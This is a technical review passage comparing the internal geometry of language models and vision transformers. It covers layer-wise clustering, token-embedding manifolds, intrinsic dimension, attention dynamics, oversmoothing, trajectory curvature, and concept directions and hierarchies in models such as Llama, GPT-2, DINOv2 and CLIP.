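With five examples in the prompt, more than 80 per cent of the questions in 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4 of Llama 3 8B were from one subject, and related subjects such as physics and chemistry were close together. The number of clusters then dropped abruptly around the middle of the network. After fine-tuning, most questions in the later layers belonged to four or five large clusters that largely matched the answer letters. In Llama 3 70B, examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as fine-tuning, even though they don't change the model's weights.

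The very high values for subjects may partly reflect repeated text. The test provides only five solved examples per subject, so if the examples come from the same subject as the question, as is usual, every five-example prompt in a subject contains the same five questions. The models could then group the prompts by their shared wording. The lower values for prompts without examples are better evidence that the models group questions by topic.

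Doimo and colleagues contrast these early subject clusters with the clusters in convolutional classifiers, most of which appear in the last few layers. But a classifier has to output the image class, whereas a language model answering a multiple-choice question never outputs the subject. It outputs the answer letter, so the letter is the proper counterpart of an image class. Clusters by letter also form in the later part of the network, though they start near the middle, while image-class clusters start in the last tenth.

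ResNet-152 and the language model also get from broad groups to final ones differently. Every dog is an animal, so ResNet-152 can reach its classes by dividing the animal cluster into smaller ones. But questions with the answer B come from all 57 subjects, so a language model has to break up its subject clusters and regroup the questions by answer letter.

Fine-tuning a language model on questions with four possible labels and one correct label makes its task much more like image classification, and its clusters by answer become clearer. By contrast, iGPT, an image model trained to predict pixels, groups photographs by class best well before its last layers. Clusters by label in late layers therefore seem to depend on training a model to output that label, whether the input is text or an image.

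## Do the patches of an image form the same structures as the tokens of a text?

In both language models and vision transformers, the tokens of a single input often point in more similar directions as they pass through the layers. The comparison is weaker for other structures. Most vision transformers have no learned table of token vectors, and nobody seems to have published the intrinsic dimension of a single image's tokens in a classifier. Language models also tend to straighten the path formed by a sentence's successive tokens, which has a natural counterpart only in video.

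### The table of word vectors

A language model takes its input vectors from a table with one row per vocabulary entry, and many analyses assume that these rows lie on a smooth surface. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this by counting the tokens inside a ball around each token as the ball's radius grows. On a smooth surface of dimension d, a plot of the log of the count against the log of the radius is a straight line with slope d.

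A token fails the test for a smooth surface if the slope changes significantly. A second, more lenient test allows the slope to fall as the ball grows. In a thin sheet, for example, the slope is 3 while the ball is smaller than the sheet's thickness and 2 once it is larger. A token fails both tests if the slope rises, as it would from 1 to 3 on a thread that leads into a solid lump.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens that fail the first test | Tokens that fail the second (small, larger radii) | Median dimension (small, larger radii) |
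|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 | 389, 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 | 4,096, 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 | 48, 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 | 108, 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the first test, but one failure rules out a smooth surface for the whole table. The remaining tokens may still be irregular, since the test can't confirm that a token is regular. However, a failure could also mean that the surface is smooth but sharply curved. The test is valid only up to a radius that depends on the curvature, and Robinson and colleagues estimated that radius by inspecting the plots for a sample of tokens.

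The dimensions in the last column depend heavily on scale, as other estimates of dimension do. For Llemma, a model for mathematics, the median at small radii is 4,096, the number of components in each vector. This can't be a real measurement, because 32,016 points are far too few to reveal that many dimensions. The differences between tokens are more convincing. An earlier paper, *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024), put the median dimension at about 16 around GPT-2 tokens that contain a digit and at about 498 around the others. Even if the second figure is rough, a single smooth surface can't have such different dimensions in different places.

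Llemma and Mistral share a vocabulary but have different irregularities, so training must produce at least some of the irregularities. In GPT-2 the irregular tokens can occur only at the start of a word, while in Pythia nearly all are word fragments. Robinson and colleagues suspect that words with several meanings are one cause. They also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will get less stable answers, but they base this on a theorem about generic transformers, not on a comparison of answers.

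### What a vision transformer has instead

A vision transformer has no token embedding table like a language model's. It multiplies every patch by the same learned matrix, then adds a learned vector for the patch's position. For the base-size model with 16-by-16 patches, the matrix is 768 by 768 and normally invertible. An invertible linear map can stretch or rotate a set of points but can't create or remove a sharp point or a branch. If the patches at a given position form an irregular set after this step, the irregularity was already in the photographs.

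A language model can put each token's vector anywhere during training, whereas a vision transformer can only choose one linear map for all patches. Applying the test of Robinson and colleagues to the vision transformer's input vectors would therefore reveal more about photographs than about the model. The model does learn a table of position vectors, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that positions close together in the image get similar vectors. But the table has only 196 positions, which is too few for the test.

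Models that represent images as discrete codes are the exception. iGPT has a table of 512 colours. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, list several larger systems that use causal attention to generate images, including VQGAN, Parti and Chameleon. In such systems, a separate network replaces each small region of the picture with an entry from a learned codebook, and a transformer then predicts these entries much as it would words. The test works on any set of points, so researchers could apply it to these tables too. Chameleon would be the most informative because it uses one vocabulary for text and images, so researchers could compare the two kinds of row in its table while holding the model and its training fixed.

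### The dimension of a single text

Text tokens and image patches are easier to compare after the input layer, since both form a token cloud at every layer. The early-to-middle peak in dimension that Viswanathan and colleagues found in Llama's token clouds also appears in Mistral, Pythia and OPT, and shuffling the tokens raises the peak in those models too. In all four models, texts whose token clouds had a higher dimension also had a higher average surprisal, the model's error in predicting each next token. This correlation already appeared in the early layers.

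They explain the correlation through the last layer, whose vectors map linearly onto the next-token scores. The dimension of the vectors is almost perfectly correlated with that of the scores (0.98, using logarithms). For the step from scores to uncertainty, suppose there are D possible next tokens and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. The average entropy of the prediction is then

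1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D

which is 1.93 nats for 10 options and 2.60 for 20, and grows roughly with the logarithm of D. Real predictions are not spread so evenly. In Llama, the correlation between the dimension of the scores and the entropy was 0.6, so dimension accounts for only about a third of the variation in entropy between texts.

### What the same experiment would mean for an image

In a vision transformer, shuffling the patches disrupts the image only if their contents move to new positions before the model adds position information. Each patch can attend to all the others, so reordering the patch vectors after that step only reorders the output and leaves the token cloud exactly the same.

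This kind of shuffling can raise the dimension before the model has processed anything. In a photograph of a clear sky that gets darker towards the top, a patch's brightness depends only on its row, so the cloud of input vectors has two dimensions, for row and column. After shuffling, brightness no longer depends on position and adds a third dimension. But Llama uses position only inside its attention layers, so shuffling a text leaves the cloud at the input unchanged. A rise in a vision transformer would therefore be comparable to the rise in text only if it exceeded the rise at the input.

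It is also unclear what should replace surprisal. The explanation for text carries over to iGPT but not to a classifier, which makes only one prediction per photograph. For a classifier, one could compare the dimension of each photograph's patches with the entropy of the class probabilities. MAE predicts pixel values for every hidden patch but gives them no probabilities, so its reconstruction error would be the closest equivalent to surprisal.

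A more practical problem is that an image may have too few patches. Viswanathan and colleagues consider their estimates reliable for texts of about 500 tokens or more. On one of their three datasets of malicious prompts, the classifier based on dimension was right 92 per cent of the time for texts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, but only 60 per cent for texts of 100 to 200. A standard vision transformer divides an image into 196 patches, too few for a reliable estimate by that standard. DINOv2 uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so an image of 448 by 448 pixels would give 1,024 patches, the same as the number of tokens in each text of the main experiment.

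Viswanathan and colleagues note that their method could be extended to other kinds of input, but there seems to be no published curve of this kind for an image classifier. The closest measurement is by Kapil and Upla, who tracked the covariance between the tokens of an image while a small vision transformer learned to classify. The tokens remained strongly related throughout the 100 epochs, and the pattern changed most in the last layer. Their measurement doesn't give a dimension, and their summary measure is hard to interpret. It divides the total size of the covariances between different tokens by the total over all entries, including each token's own variance. With 197 tokens, almost all entries are between different tokens, so the ratio would be 0.91 even if each covariance were only a twentieth of a token's variance.

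### Why attention might pull tokens together

Mathematicians have tried to derive the shape of the token cloud from the attention mechanism itself. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, treat tokens as particles and depth as time. Token i moves at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ₁Vx₁ + Pᵢ₂Vx₂ + … + PᵢₙVxₙ

where Pᵢⱼ is the attention that token i gives to token j, and the matrix V determines what each token passes on. As depth grows without limit, the tokens form clusters whose shape depends mainly on V. If V leaves vectors unchanged, the tokens (rescaled to offset their overall growth) almost always move to the corners of a polytope, and there are far fewer corners than tokens. If V reverses every vector, they can all shrink to zero. If V has a single largest eigenvalue and it is positive, the rescaled tokens approach at most three parallel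 hyperplanes, so they form groups along one direction but may still differ along all the others.

The theory includes only one attention head, without feed-forward blocks or layer normalisation. It also assumes that every layer has the same weights, which is true of some models, such as ALBERT, but not of most. Nothing in the theory refers to language. It lets every token attend to every other, so it describes a vision transformer or BERT better than it describes Llama.

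With causal attention, the first token can attend only to itself, so it turns towards the direction that the value matrix V stretches most, or towards the opposite one. Each later token is influenced only by itself and the tokens before it. Nguyen and colleagues proved in 2026 that the tokens converge to these two directions if V's largest eigenvalue is positive. If it is negative, they may end up elsewhere. The proof requires V to be symmetric, with the same eigenvectors at every depth, and restricts the form of the query and key matrices. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that trained models are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly. They checked the result in simulations, one of which passed 64 tokens through 5,000 identical layers in two dimensions. Real models have a few dozen layers, so their tokens may never get close to these final positions.

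Nguyen and colleagues report that earlier simulations with full attention also produced two clusters. Causal attention may therefore affect how tokens reach the clusters more than where the clusters are. The first token of a text settles independently of the rest, which no patch can do in most vision transformers.

Attention doesn't always bring tokens closer together. In *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025) combined the query, key and value weights into one matrix and used it to weight the distances between tokens. They proved that when this matrix is symmetric, the weighted distances never grow if all its eigenvalues are negative and never shrink if all are positive. They also found that rotary position encoding, which many language models use, tends to drive tokens apart, while absolute position vectors,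 like those in the original vision transformer, had little effect. A difference between text tokens and image patches could therefore come from how the model encodes position rather than from the data.

Pham and colleagues also trained a 24-layer language model on Wikipedia text while constraining its weights to fit their theory. In its later layers, groups of tokens moved in similar directions, even though the model included feed-forward blocks and normalisation. This suggests that clustering can persist in a complete model, although the constraints make this model less representative of ordinary ones.

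### Do patches grow alike with depth?

Researchers call it oversmoothing when the tokens of an input become more similar through the layers. They usually measure it as the average cosine similarity between all pairs of different tokens, as *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) does for the patches in each layer of a 24-layer DeiT. This similarity rises with depth in DeiT. *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification* reports that it also rises in Swin, which limits attention to small windows of the image.

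The rise in similarity also occurs in text models. *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!* (2023) reports it both in DeiT and in a BERT model fine-tuned to judge how similar two sentences are. But some models of each kind don't show a steady rise. In *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) measured whether the tokens' vectors become equal, whether they point the same way, and whether they spread over fewer directions. By the first two measures, tokens grew more alike with depth in all four models trained on ImageNet. The number of directions stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models and fell further in deeper ones. In a very small vision transformer trained on CIFAR, a set of tiny pictures, patches became less alike by all three measures. In a version of BERT, the measures went up and down from layer to layer.

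Dovonon and colleagues explain this variation through the residual connection, which adds each layer's input to its output. In their simplified transformer, every layer uses the same attention weights, so we can split the tokens' vectors into patterns that each layer multiplies by a fixed factor. One pattern is the part shared by all tokens, and the others are differences between tokens. Without the residual connection, attention multiplies the shared part by 1 and each difference by a number between −1 and 1, so the differences shrink toward zero over many layers.

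Suppose attention multiplies a difference between tokens by 0.2 and leaves the part they share unchanged, while the value and output weights multiply both by h. Without a residual connection, h doesn't affect the ratio of the difference to the shared part. After 12 layers, that ratio falls to 0.2¹², or about four billionths, of its original value. With the connection, each layer multiplies the shared part by 1 + h and the difference by 1 + 0.2h. If h is 0.5, these factors are 1.5 and 1.1, and after 12 layers the ratio falls to 2.4 per cent of its original value. If h is −0.5, they are 0.5 and 0.9, and the ratio grows by a factor of more than 1,000. Whether tokens become alike therefore depends on the weights that training produces.

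The analysis leaves out feed-forward blocks, which can also counteract smoothing. These blocks process each token separately and can amplify small differences between tokens. They can't restore a difference that has vanished, because identical vectors produce identical outputs.

How similar an image's patches become seems to depend heavily on the training objective. *A Study on Transformer Configuration and Training Objective* (2022) compared two 48-layer vision transformers. The cosine similarity between patches generally rose with depth in the one trained on class labels but stayed constant in the one trained with MAE. This makes sense because MAE has to reconstruct each hidden patch, which requires patches to remain distinct, whereas a classifier only has to produce one label for the whole image. The average standard deviation of the patch vectors increased with depth in both models, but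 this doesn't rule out smoothing in the classifier, because vectors that grow longer can spread farther apart even as they point in more similar directions.

In a classifier, patch vectors may be similar in the last layer because they all contain information about the label. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) found that patch vectors in a vision transformer mostly describe their own part of the image until the last layer, which spreads information about the whole image to all of them. After this layer, the label could be predicted from a single patch for 75.75 per cent of the validation images on average, and for 80.16 per cent with the best patch position. The paper's explanation is that the class token needs information about the whole image, but the model processes all tokens in the same way. If so, the similarity comes from how the classifier gathers information for its answer,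 and doesn't show that information faded gradually through the network.

The same reason for tokens to become alike does not apply to language models, because they predict a different next word at each position. Yet cosines between tokens in a prompt rise with depth in Llama, so tokens can share a direction and still give different predictions. A large offset common to all tokens would raise their cosines without shrinking the differences between them. In both kinds of model, measuring distances as well as cosines would help to distinguish such an offset from real smoothing. Measures of rank need a further check, because a few outlier patches can lower them even if the rest stay distinct.

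### Straight paths through sentences and videos

The measures so far ignore the order of the tokens. Curvature depends on it. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the vectors of successive tokens at one layer, the step from one to the next is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the curvature at that point is the angle between successive steps:

cₖ = arccos( vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖) )

Researchers average this angle over the sentence. It is 0° for a straight line. It is 120° for unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, because each step moves away from the point the previous step moved towards. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) adds a second measure, Menger curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the circle through three points on the path. Unlike the angle, it depends on the length of the steps.

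*Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories* (Hosseini and Fedorenko, 2023) measured the curvature of the paths that the token vectors of 8,408 sentences form in GPT-2 models. In the largest model, with 48 layers, the average curvature fell from the first layers to the middle ones and then rose somewhat. An untrained copy showed no systematic change. Larger models straightened sentences more, and so did models trained on more text, up to about 100 million words. Hosseini and Fedorenko suggest that a straight path makes the next step easier to predict because the model can continue the line. They attribute the later rise to the need to convert the vectors back into words.

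They also gave the model the first three tokens of a sentence and let it write the next seven. The model's continuations followed straighter paths than the original ones. But the model always chose the most probable token, which made its text unusually predictable and weakens this result as evidence for their explanation.

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) provide better support with an intervention in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. They found that curvature over the recent context correlates with the entropy of the next-token prediction in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. When they altered the curvature by shifting vectors along the path, the entropy changed too. Shifts not aligned with the path had no effect.

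Applying the curvature formula to patches requires choosing an order, and the choice can determine the result. Suppose each patch's vector consists only of its row and column in a 14-by-14 grid. Reading every row from left to right, as in a text, gives an average curvature of about 24°, all of it from the jumps between rows. Reading alternate rows backwards gives about 12° for the same vectors. Models like iGPT and AIM are an exception because they predict the parts of an image in a fixed order, and the curvature along that order could be related to their predictions.

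A video, with each frame as one point, is a more natural counterpart to a sentence. The idea of straightening came from research on vision. As Hosseini and Fedorenko recount, Hénaff and colleagues found evidence in 2019 that human vision straightens the path of a video, but they found no straightening in AlexNet. They suggested that straightening might appear only in systems whose objective involves prediction.

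Later results don't support that restriction. In *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2026) passed videos frame by frame through image models from 2022 or earlier. In ordinary classifiers, both convolutional networks and vision transformers, the path was more curved by the end of the network than in the pixels. The same was true of DINO, although its path was straighter than a comparable supervised model's. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to cause errors) had straighter paths than ordinary ones, and most had straighter paths than the pixels. These models were trained to classify still images, without a predictive objective. In *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks*, Toosi and Issa (2023) likewise found that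 robustness to noise can produce straightening without a predictive objective or training on videos.

This may be because small changes to the input move a robust model's vectors less, so the small differences between frames are less likely to change the path's direction at every step. But robustness in general isn't enough, since Harrington and colleagues found no comparable straightening in models built to withstand image corruptions or small shifts of the picture. They didn't find it in MAE either. The benefit of adversarial training also didn't extend to models that predict the next frame of a video, and they consider a straight representation unhelpful for such models. These models have to produce pixels, whose path is strongly curved, so their last layers may bend the path again, as GPT-2's do. Measuring their middle layers would be a fairer comparison with text.

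Straightening can also be a training objective. *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences* (2024) trains a network to map successive frames to points on a straighter path. Natural videos contain too few kinds of object for this training (one common collection has only 30 classes), so the paper makes artificial videos by gradually changing still images. The frames of these videos have a natural order, which the patches of a photograph lack. A similar procedure could measure curvature in image models that have never processed video.

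## Do concepts take the same shape in image models as in language models?

Both language models and image models have directions that correspond to concepts, such as "animal" or "left side of the picture". But researchers use different methods to look for these directions in each kind of model, and some of the structure they report also appears in random vectors or raw pixels. The clearest difference between text and images is that image vectors partly reflect a hierarchy of concepts before any training, whereas text vectors reflect it only after training.

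### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept is a direction in a model's representation space, and a representation is a sum of a few such directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. The vector for a brown rabbit would be roughly some amount of "rabbit" plus some amount of "brown". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that this is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. The best-known results on text and on images test different versions.

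*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) makes the hypothesis precise for the last step of a language model, where the model scores each word by the dot product of the word's output vector with the vector for the text so far. A direction represents "animal" if adding it to the text's vector makes animal words more likely but doesn't change the odds between a mammal and a bird, or between English and French. This requires all animal words to have the same dot product with the direction. Park and colleagues use that shared value to set the direction's length, so that concepts can be added and subtracted as vectors. They then prove that the difference between the vectors for a narrower concept and a broader one is perpendicular to the broader concept's vector.

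As an example in three dimensions, let "animal" be (1, 0, 0), "mammal" (1, 1, 0) and "bird" (1, 0, 1), and let the output vectors be (1, 1, −1) for "dog", (1, −1, 1) for "parrot" and (0, 0, 0) for "oak". Adding the animal vector to the text's vector raises the scores of "dog" and "parrot" by 1 each. Both become 2.7 times as likely relative to "oak", and the odds between them stay the same. The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1, 0), at right angles to "animal". If the animal vector were tilted to (1, 0.5, 0), adding it would raise the score of "dog" by 1.5 and that of "parrot" by only 0.5, so it would also make "dog" more likely relative to "parrot".

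### Would random vectors show the same right angles?

Park and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, using WordNet, a database that sorts English words into broader and narrower categories. They whitened the model's output vectors, rescaling them to vary equally in all directions, and then estimated a vector for each of 593 noun concepts from 70 per cent of the concept's words. The concept's remaining words had about the predicted dot product with this vector, while random words had a dot product near zero. The cosine between a broad concept's vector and the difference between the broad and narrower concepts' vectors was also close to zero.

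*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* counters that the right angles appear almost everywhere. Using the same code, it found them for categories filled with random objects and for untrained output vectors. Even "joy" and "sadness" were roughly at right angles, although opposites would be expected to point in opposite directions.

The reason is that whitening makes most word vectors nearly perpendicular, and nested averages of perpendicular vectors always produce the right angle. Suppose three tokens, a, b and c, have perpendicular vectors of length 1. An invented category, "blegg", contains all three, and a narrower one, "lant", contains only a. Under the definition of Park and colleagues, the vector for "blegg" is the average of the three. Its dot product with a is 1/3 and its dot product with itself is also 1/3, so its dot product with the step from "blegg" to "lant"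 is zero. (The critique uses the sum of the three vectors instead of the average, which would give −2, but its conclusion is correct once the length is right.)

Park and colleagues ran a control for the effect of nested sets. They estimated each concept from a separate random 70 per cent of its words, so that the narrower set no longer lay wholly inside the broader one. The real vectors still gave right angles, but when they randomly reassigned the vectors to words, the cosine moved to about −0.2. This is much better evidence than their other control, which replaced the broad concept with a random one and found cosines far from zero. For any two unrelated vectors of equal length, the step from one to the other has a cosine of −0.71 with the first, so that control would have given cosines far from zero whatever the model had learned.

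Even if the hierarchy in Gemma is real, the model may not need a special mechanism to produce it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from the observation that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. Suppose "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" each have a similarity of 1 with themselves, 0.5 with the other plant or animal in their pair, and 0.2 with the words in the other pair. Apart from what all four words share, the largest pattern in these similarities separates plants from animals, with a size of 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.1. The patterns that separate flower from tree and bird from fish each have a size of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The plant-animal pattern is larger whenever similarity is higher within pairs than between them.

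Nava and Wyart found this order, from broad splits to fine ones, in Gemma's output vectors and in word2vec, a much simpler model based on word co-occurrence. They conclude that the approximate right angles follow from the statistics of word pairs. The arithmetic isn't specific to words, so photographs would produce the same pattern if related things look more alike than unrelated ones.

Park and colleagues' definition is harder to apply to images. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that their method covers only output vectors and single-token concepts, so it can't handle the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. DINOv2 has no vocabulary, so there are no odds between words to hold constant. Researchers who study it therefore usually test the other half of the hypothesis, that a representation is a sum of a few directions.

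### A dictionary of directions for DINOv2

The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the representations of a larger one. Its encoder turns each vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds the results. Training makes the sum match the original vector as closely as possible. If the hypothesis is right, a few directions should be enough to match each vector well, and the learned directions should be nearly perpendicular, so that concepts interfere with one another as little as possible.

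Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE on the base-size DINOv2, whose vectors have 768 coordinates. The SAE had 32,000 directions and combined about eight of them to approximate each token's vector. These approximations accounted for more than 88 per cent of the variation in the token vectors over 1.4 million ImageNet pictures, which strongly supports the claim that a few directions are enough to describe each token.

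They then trained linear readouts for three tasks and checked which directions each one used. Classification used the widest range of directions. For several classes, the most important ones included a direction that was active everywhere except on the object. Its activation disappeared when the researchers removed the object from the picture, so it was not simply detecting background. Outlining objects relied on directions that were active along borders, and estimating depth relied on directions for perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. The 100 most important directions for a task were more similar to one another than random directions were, so each task used a fairly small part of the space.

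Other results fit the hypothesis less well. Three of the 32,000 directions were active across the whole dataset, and they indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. The directions were also further from perpendicular than random ones. With 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine between any two must be at least about 0.036, but the learned dictionary was far above this minimum, and training had moved it further away. Some pairs, such as those for white and black shirts, were almost exactly opposite.

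The design of the SAE may explain part of this. Fel and colleagues required each direction to be a weighted average of real token vectors, which makes the directions more stable from one training run to the next. But DINOv2's vectors tend to point in similar directions, so averages of them will too. The SAE also doesn't allow negative coefficients, so it needs two directions to represent an axis from white to black, when one would otherwise be enough. An SAE without these two restrictions, trained on the same vectors, would show how much of the geometry comes from DINOv2 rather than the SAE.

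They also found a correlation of only 0.28 between how often two directions were active together and how similar they were. This seems to contradict the text results, where words that occur together get similar vectors, but the SAE's design lowers the correlation whatever the model's own geometry. The SAE can use only eight directions per patch, so it gains little from using two that are nearly identical.

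### Regions instead of directions

Fel and colleagues next looked at the patches within single images, without using the SAE. A few principal components covered most of the variation among an image's patches, and when the researchers coloured each patch by its first three components, the colours changed smoothly across objects. Position alone didn't explain this, because the colours still changed smoothly after the researchers removed the position information, which had shrunk to a plane by the last layers.

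Under the Minkowski representation hypothesis, each token is a sum of points from several convex regions. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Each region consists of all the weighted averages of a few landmarks, called archetypes. One region might contain animals, with a rabbit as one landmark, and others might contain colours and textures. Suppose colour runs from white at (0, 0) to brown at (1, 0), and depth from near at (0, 0) to far at (0, 1). Every token is then in a square with sides of length 1, and a half-brown patch at middle distance is at (0.5, 0.5). The point (5, 0) would mean very brown if brown were a direction, but it represents nothing if colour is a region, because nothing can be browner than (1, 0).

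The hypothesis comes partly from how attention works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, and the layer adds the heads' outputs together. Attention works the same way in language models, so this argument gives no reason to expect concepts to take a different shape there. The argument is incomplete for both kinds of model, because it leaves out the feed-forward blocks and because value vectors change with every input, while the hypothesis needs landmarks that stay the same across images.

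The evidence so far doesn't show which of the two accounts is right, and Fel and colleagues call it preliminary. They found that a straight line between two tokens soon leaves the area where real tokens occur, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it. A sum of convex regions is itself convex, so it would contain the whole straight line between any two of its points. Their account can therefore explain the result only because each token uses just a few of the regions, and different tokens use different ones. The linear account explains it just as easily, because the midpoint between two tokens that each use eight directions, with none in common, would need sixteen.

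They also reconstructed each image's tokens as weighted averages of ten landmarks, with less error than the SAE. However, they fitted the landmarks to each image separately, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. A single photograph contains few kinds of things, so we would expect ten well-chosen landmarks to reconstruct its tokens well whichever account is right.

A better test would be to add more and more of the "rabbit" direction to a token and measure how strongly the model treats it as a rabbit. Under the linear account the effect should keep growing, while under the regional account it should peak at the landmark and then decline. A plateau would not be enough to support the regional account, because normalisation rescales very long vectors and so limits the effect under either account.

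Even if the regional account is correct, one layer's representations aren't enough to determine which regions produced them. A regular hexagon, for instance, is the sum of three line segments, but also of two triangles. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to find the right decomposition.

### Can people recognise the directions?

An SAE can reconstruct vectors well from directions that people can't interpret. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted a test from research on language models to check whether an SAE's directions are interpretable. They cut each image into a 4-by-4 grid and had one model write a caption for every cell. A language model then received the captions and activations for each cell of five images that strongly activated an SAE direction, and described what the direction responded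 to. Using only this description, it predicted the activations in ten other images, half of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

The table compares three SAE designs, each tested on patch vectors from three models (DINOv2, an ordinary ViT, and SigLIP, which is a relative of CLIP) with three image collections. For each design, it gives the range over the nine combinations of model and image collection, except in the last column, which gives the average. Coherence measures how far the directions are from perpendicular, and 0 is ideal.

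| SAE design | Directions active at once | Variation reconstructed | Coherence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | About 50% | 93–99% | 0.21–0.31 | 0.26 |
| TopK | About 20% | 90–99% | 0.75–1.00 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.84–0.99 | 0.35 |

All the SAEs reconstructed the vectors well, but no combination scored above 0.43. The hypothesis also predicts that sparse codes and perpendicular directions occur together, but here the sparser designs had directions that were less perpendicular. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that neither property shows whether people can understand the directions. However, they compared only three designs, and one of them used half of its directions at once, too many to count as a sum of a few concepts.

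A low score may reflect a bad caption instead of a meaningless direction, because a caption loses much of what is in a picture. When 16 people did the same task, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but the test used only 14 images and two directions, and the confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Chiaburu and colleagues cite a score of about 0.15 for an SAE on a language model and about 0.65 for one on a protein model. These figures come from different SAEs and explaining models, so they can't be used to rank the modalities, but they give no reason to think that directions in image models are harder to understand than those in language models.

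### Hierarchies in image-text models

CLIP and similar models put pictures and words in the same space, so researchers can compare both with the same hierarchy. In *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) tested whether CLIP's vectors for ImageNet photographs follow such a hierarchy. They checked whether narrower concepts cluster around the broader one they belong to, with separate branches kept apart, and whether the step from a broader concept to a narrower one is perpendicular to the broader one, as Park and colleagues predicted. Most branches were tightly clustered, and the steps were close to perpendicular.

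The right angles are again weak evidence of a learned hierarchy. Each class vector was the average of the class's images, and each broader concept's vector was the average of the concepts directly below it. The steps from an average to its members always sum to zero, so their dot products with the average also sum to zero. If the members are also equally long and equally similar to one another, every step is exactly perpendicular to the average, even when the classes are grouped at random. The clustering is more informative, but averaging also brings a broad concept closer to its members, so the clustering needs to be compared with that in shuffled hierarchies.

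Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*. In a perfect hierarchy, "dog" would be more similar to every breed of dog than to anything on another branch, such as "cat" or "lorry". For each broad concept, they computed the percentage of concepts on other branches that violate this rule. The table gives the average percentages for image vectors, using the WordNet hierarchy and the same hierarchy with its concepts shuffled.

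| Image vectors | Violations, real hierarchy | Violations, shuffled hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained CLIP encoder | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| Trained CLIP encoder | 3.0% | 32.9% |
| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

Raw pixels already follow WordNet's hierarchy much better than chance, and an untrained encoder preserves this. Only an image model's improvement over the pixels or an untrained copy can therefore be credited to training. In CLIP that improvement is large, with violations falling from about half of the shuffled figure to less than a tenth.

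Text vectors had many violations before training and few afterwards, which makes sense because the words "dog" and "wolf" don't resemble each other in the way the animals do. So in text, a hierarchy that matches WordNet is good evidence of learning, unless the test produces the match automatically, as the right-angle test can.

Nguyen, Ding and colleagues also explain how the text vectors could acquire the hierarchy from the images. People caption a picture of a labrador as "labrador", "dog" or "animal". Training pulls the vector for "labrador" towards pictures of labradors, and the vector for "dog" towards the average of pictures of all breeds, so the words end up arranged like the pictures. They prove a version of this in which training changes only the text vectors, although CLIP trains both. Gemma-2B acquired a hierarchy without any pictures, presumably from which words occur together.

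Image-text models that classified more accurately tended to agree less with human category hierarchies. In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) built hierarchies from the class vectors of 13 models by repeatedly merging the most similar classes, then compared the results with three hierarchies made by people. The correlations between accuracy and agreement were negative for all three, between about −0.2 and −0.45. Hierarchies built from text vectors agreed with the human ones slightly more than those built from image vectors, by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, but image vectors classified pictures 22 percentage points more accurately.

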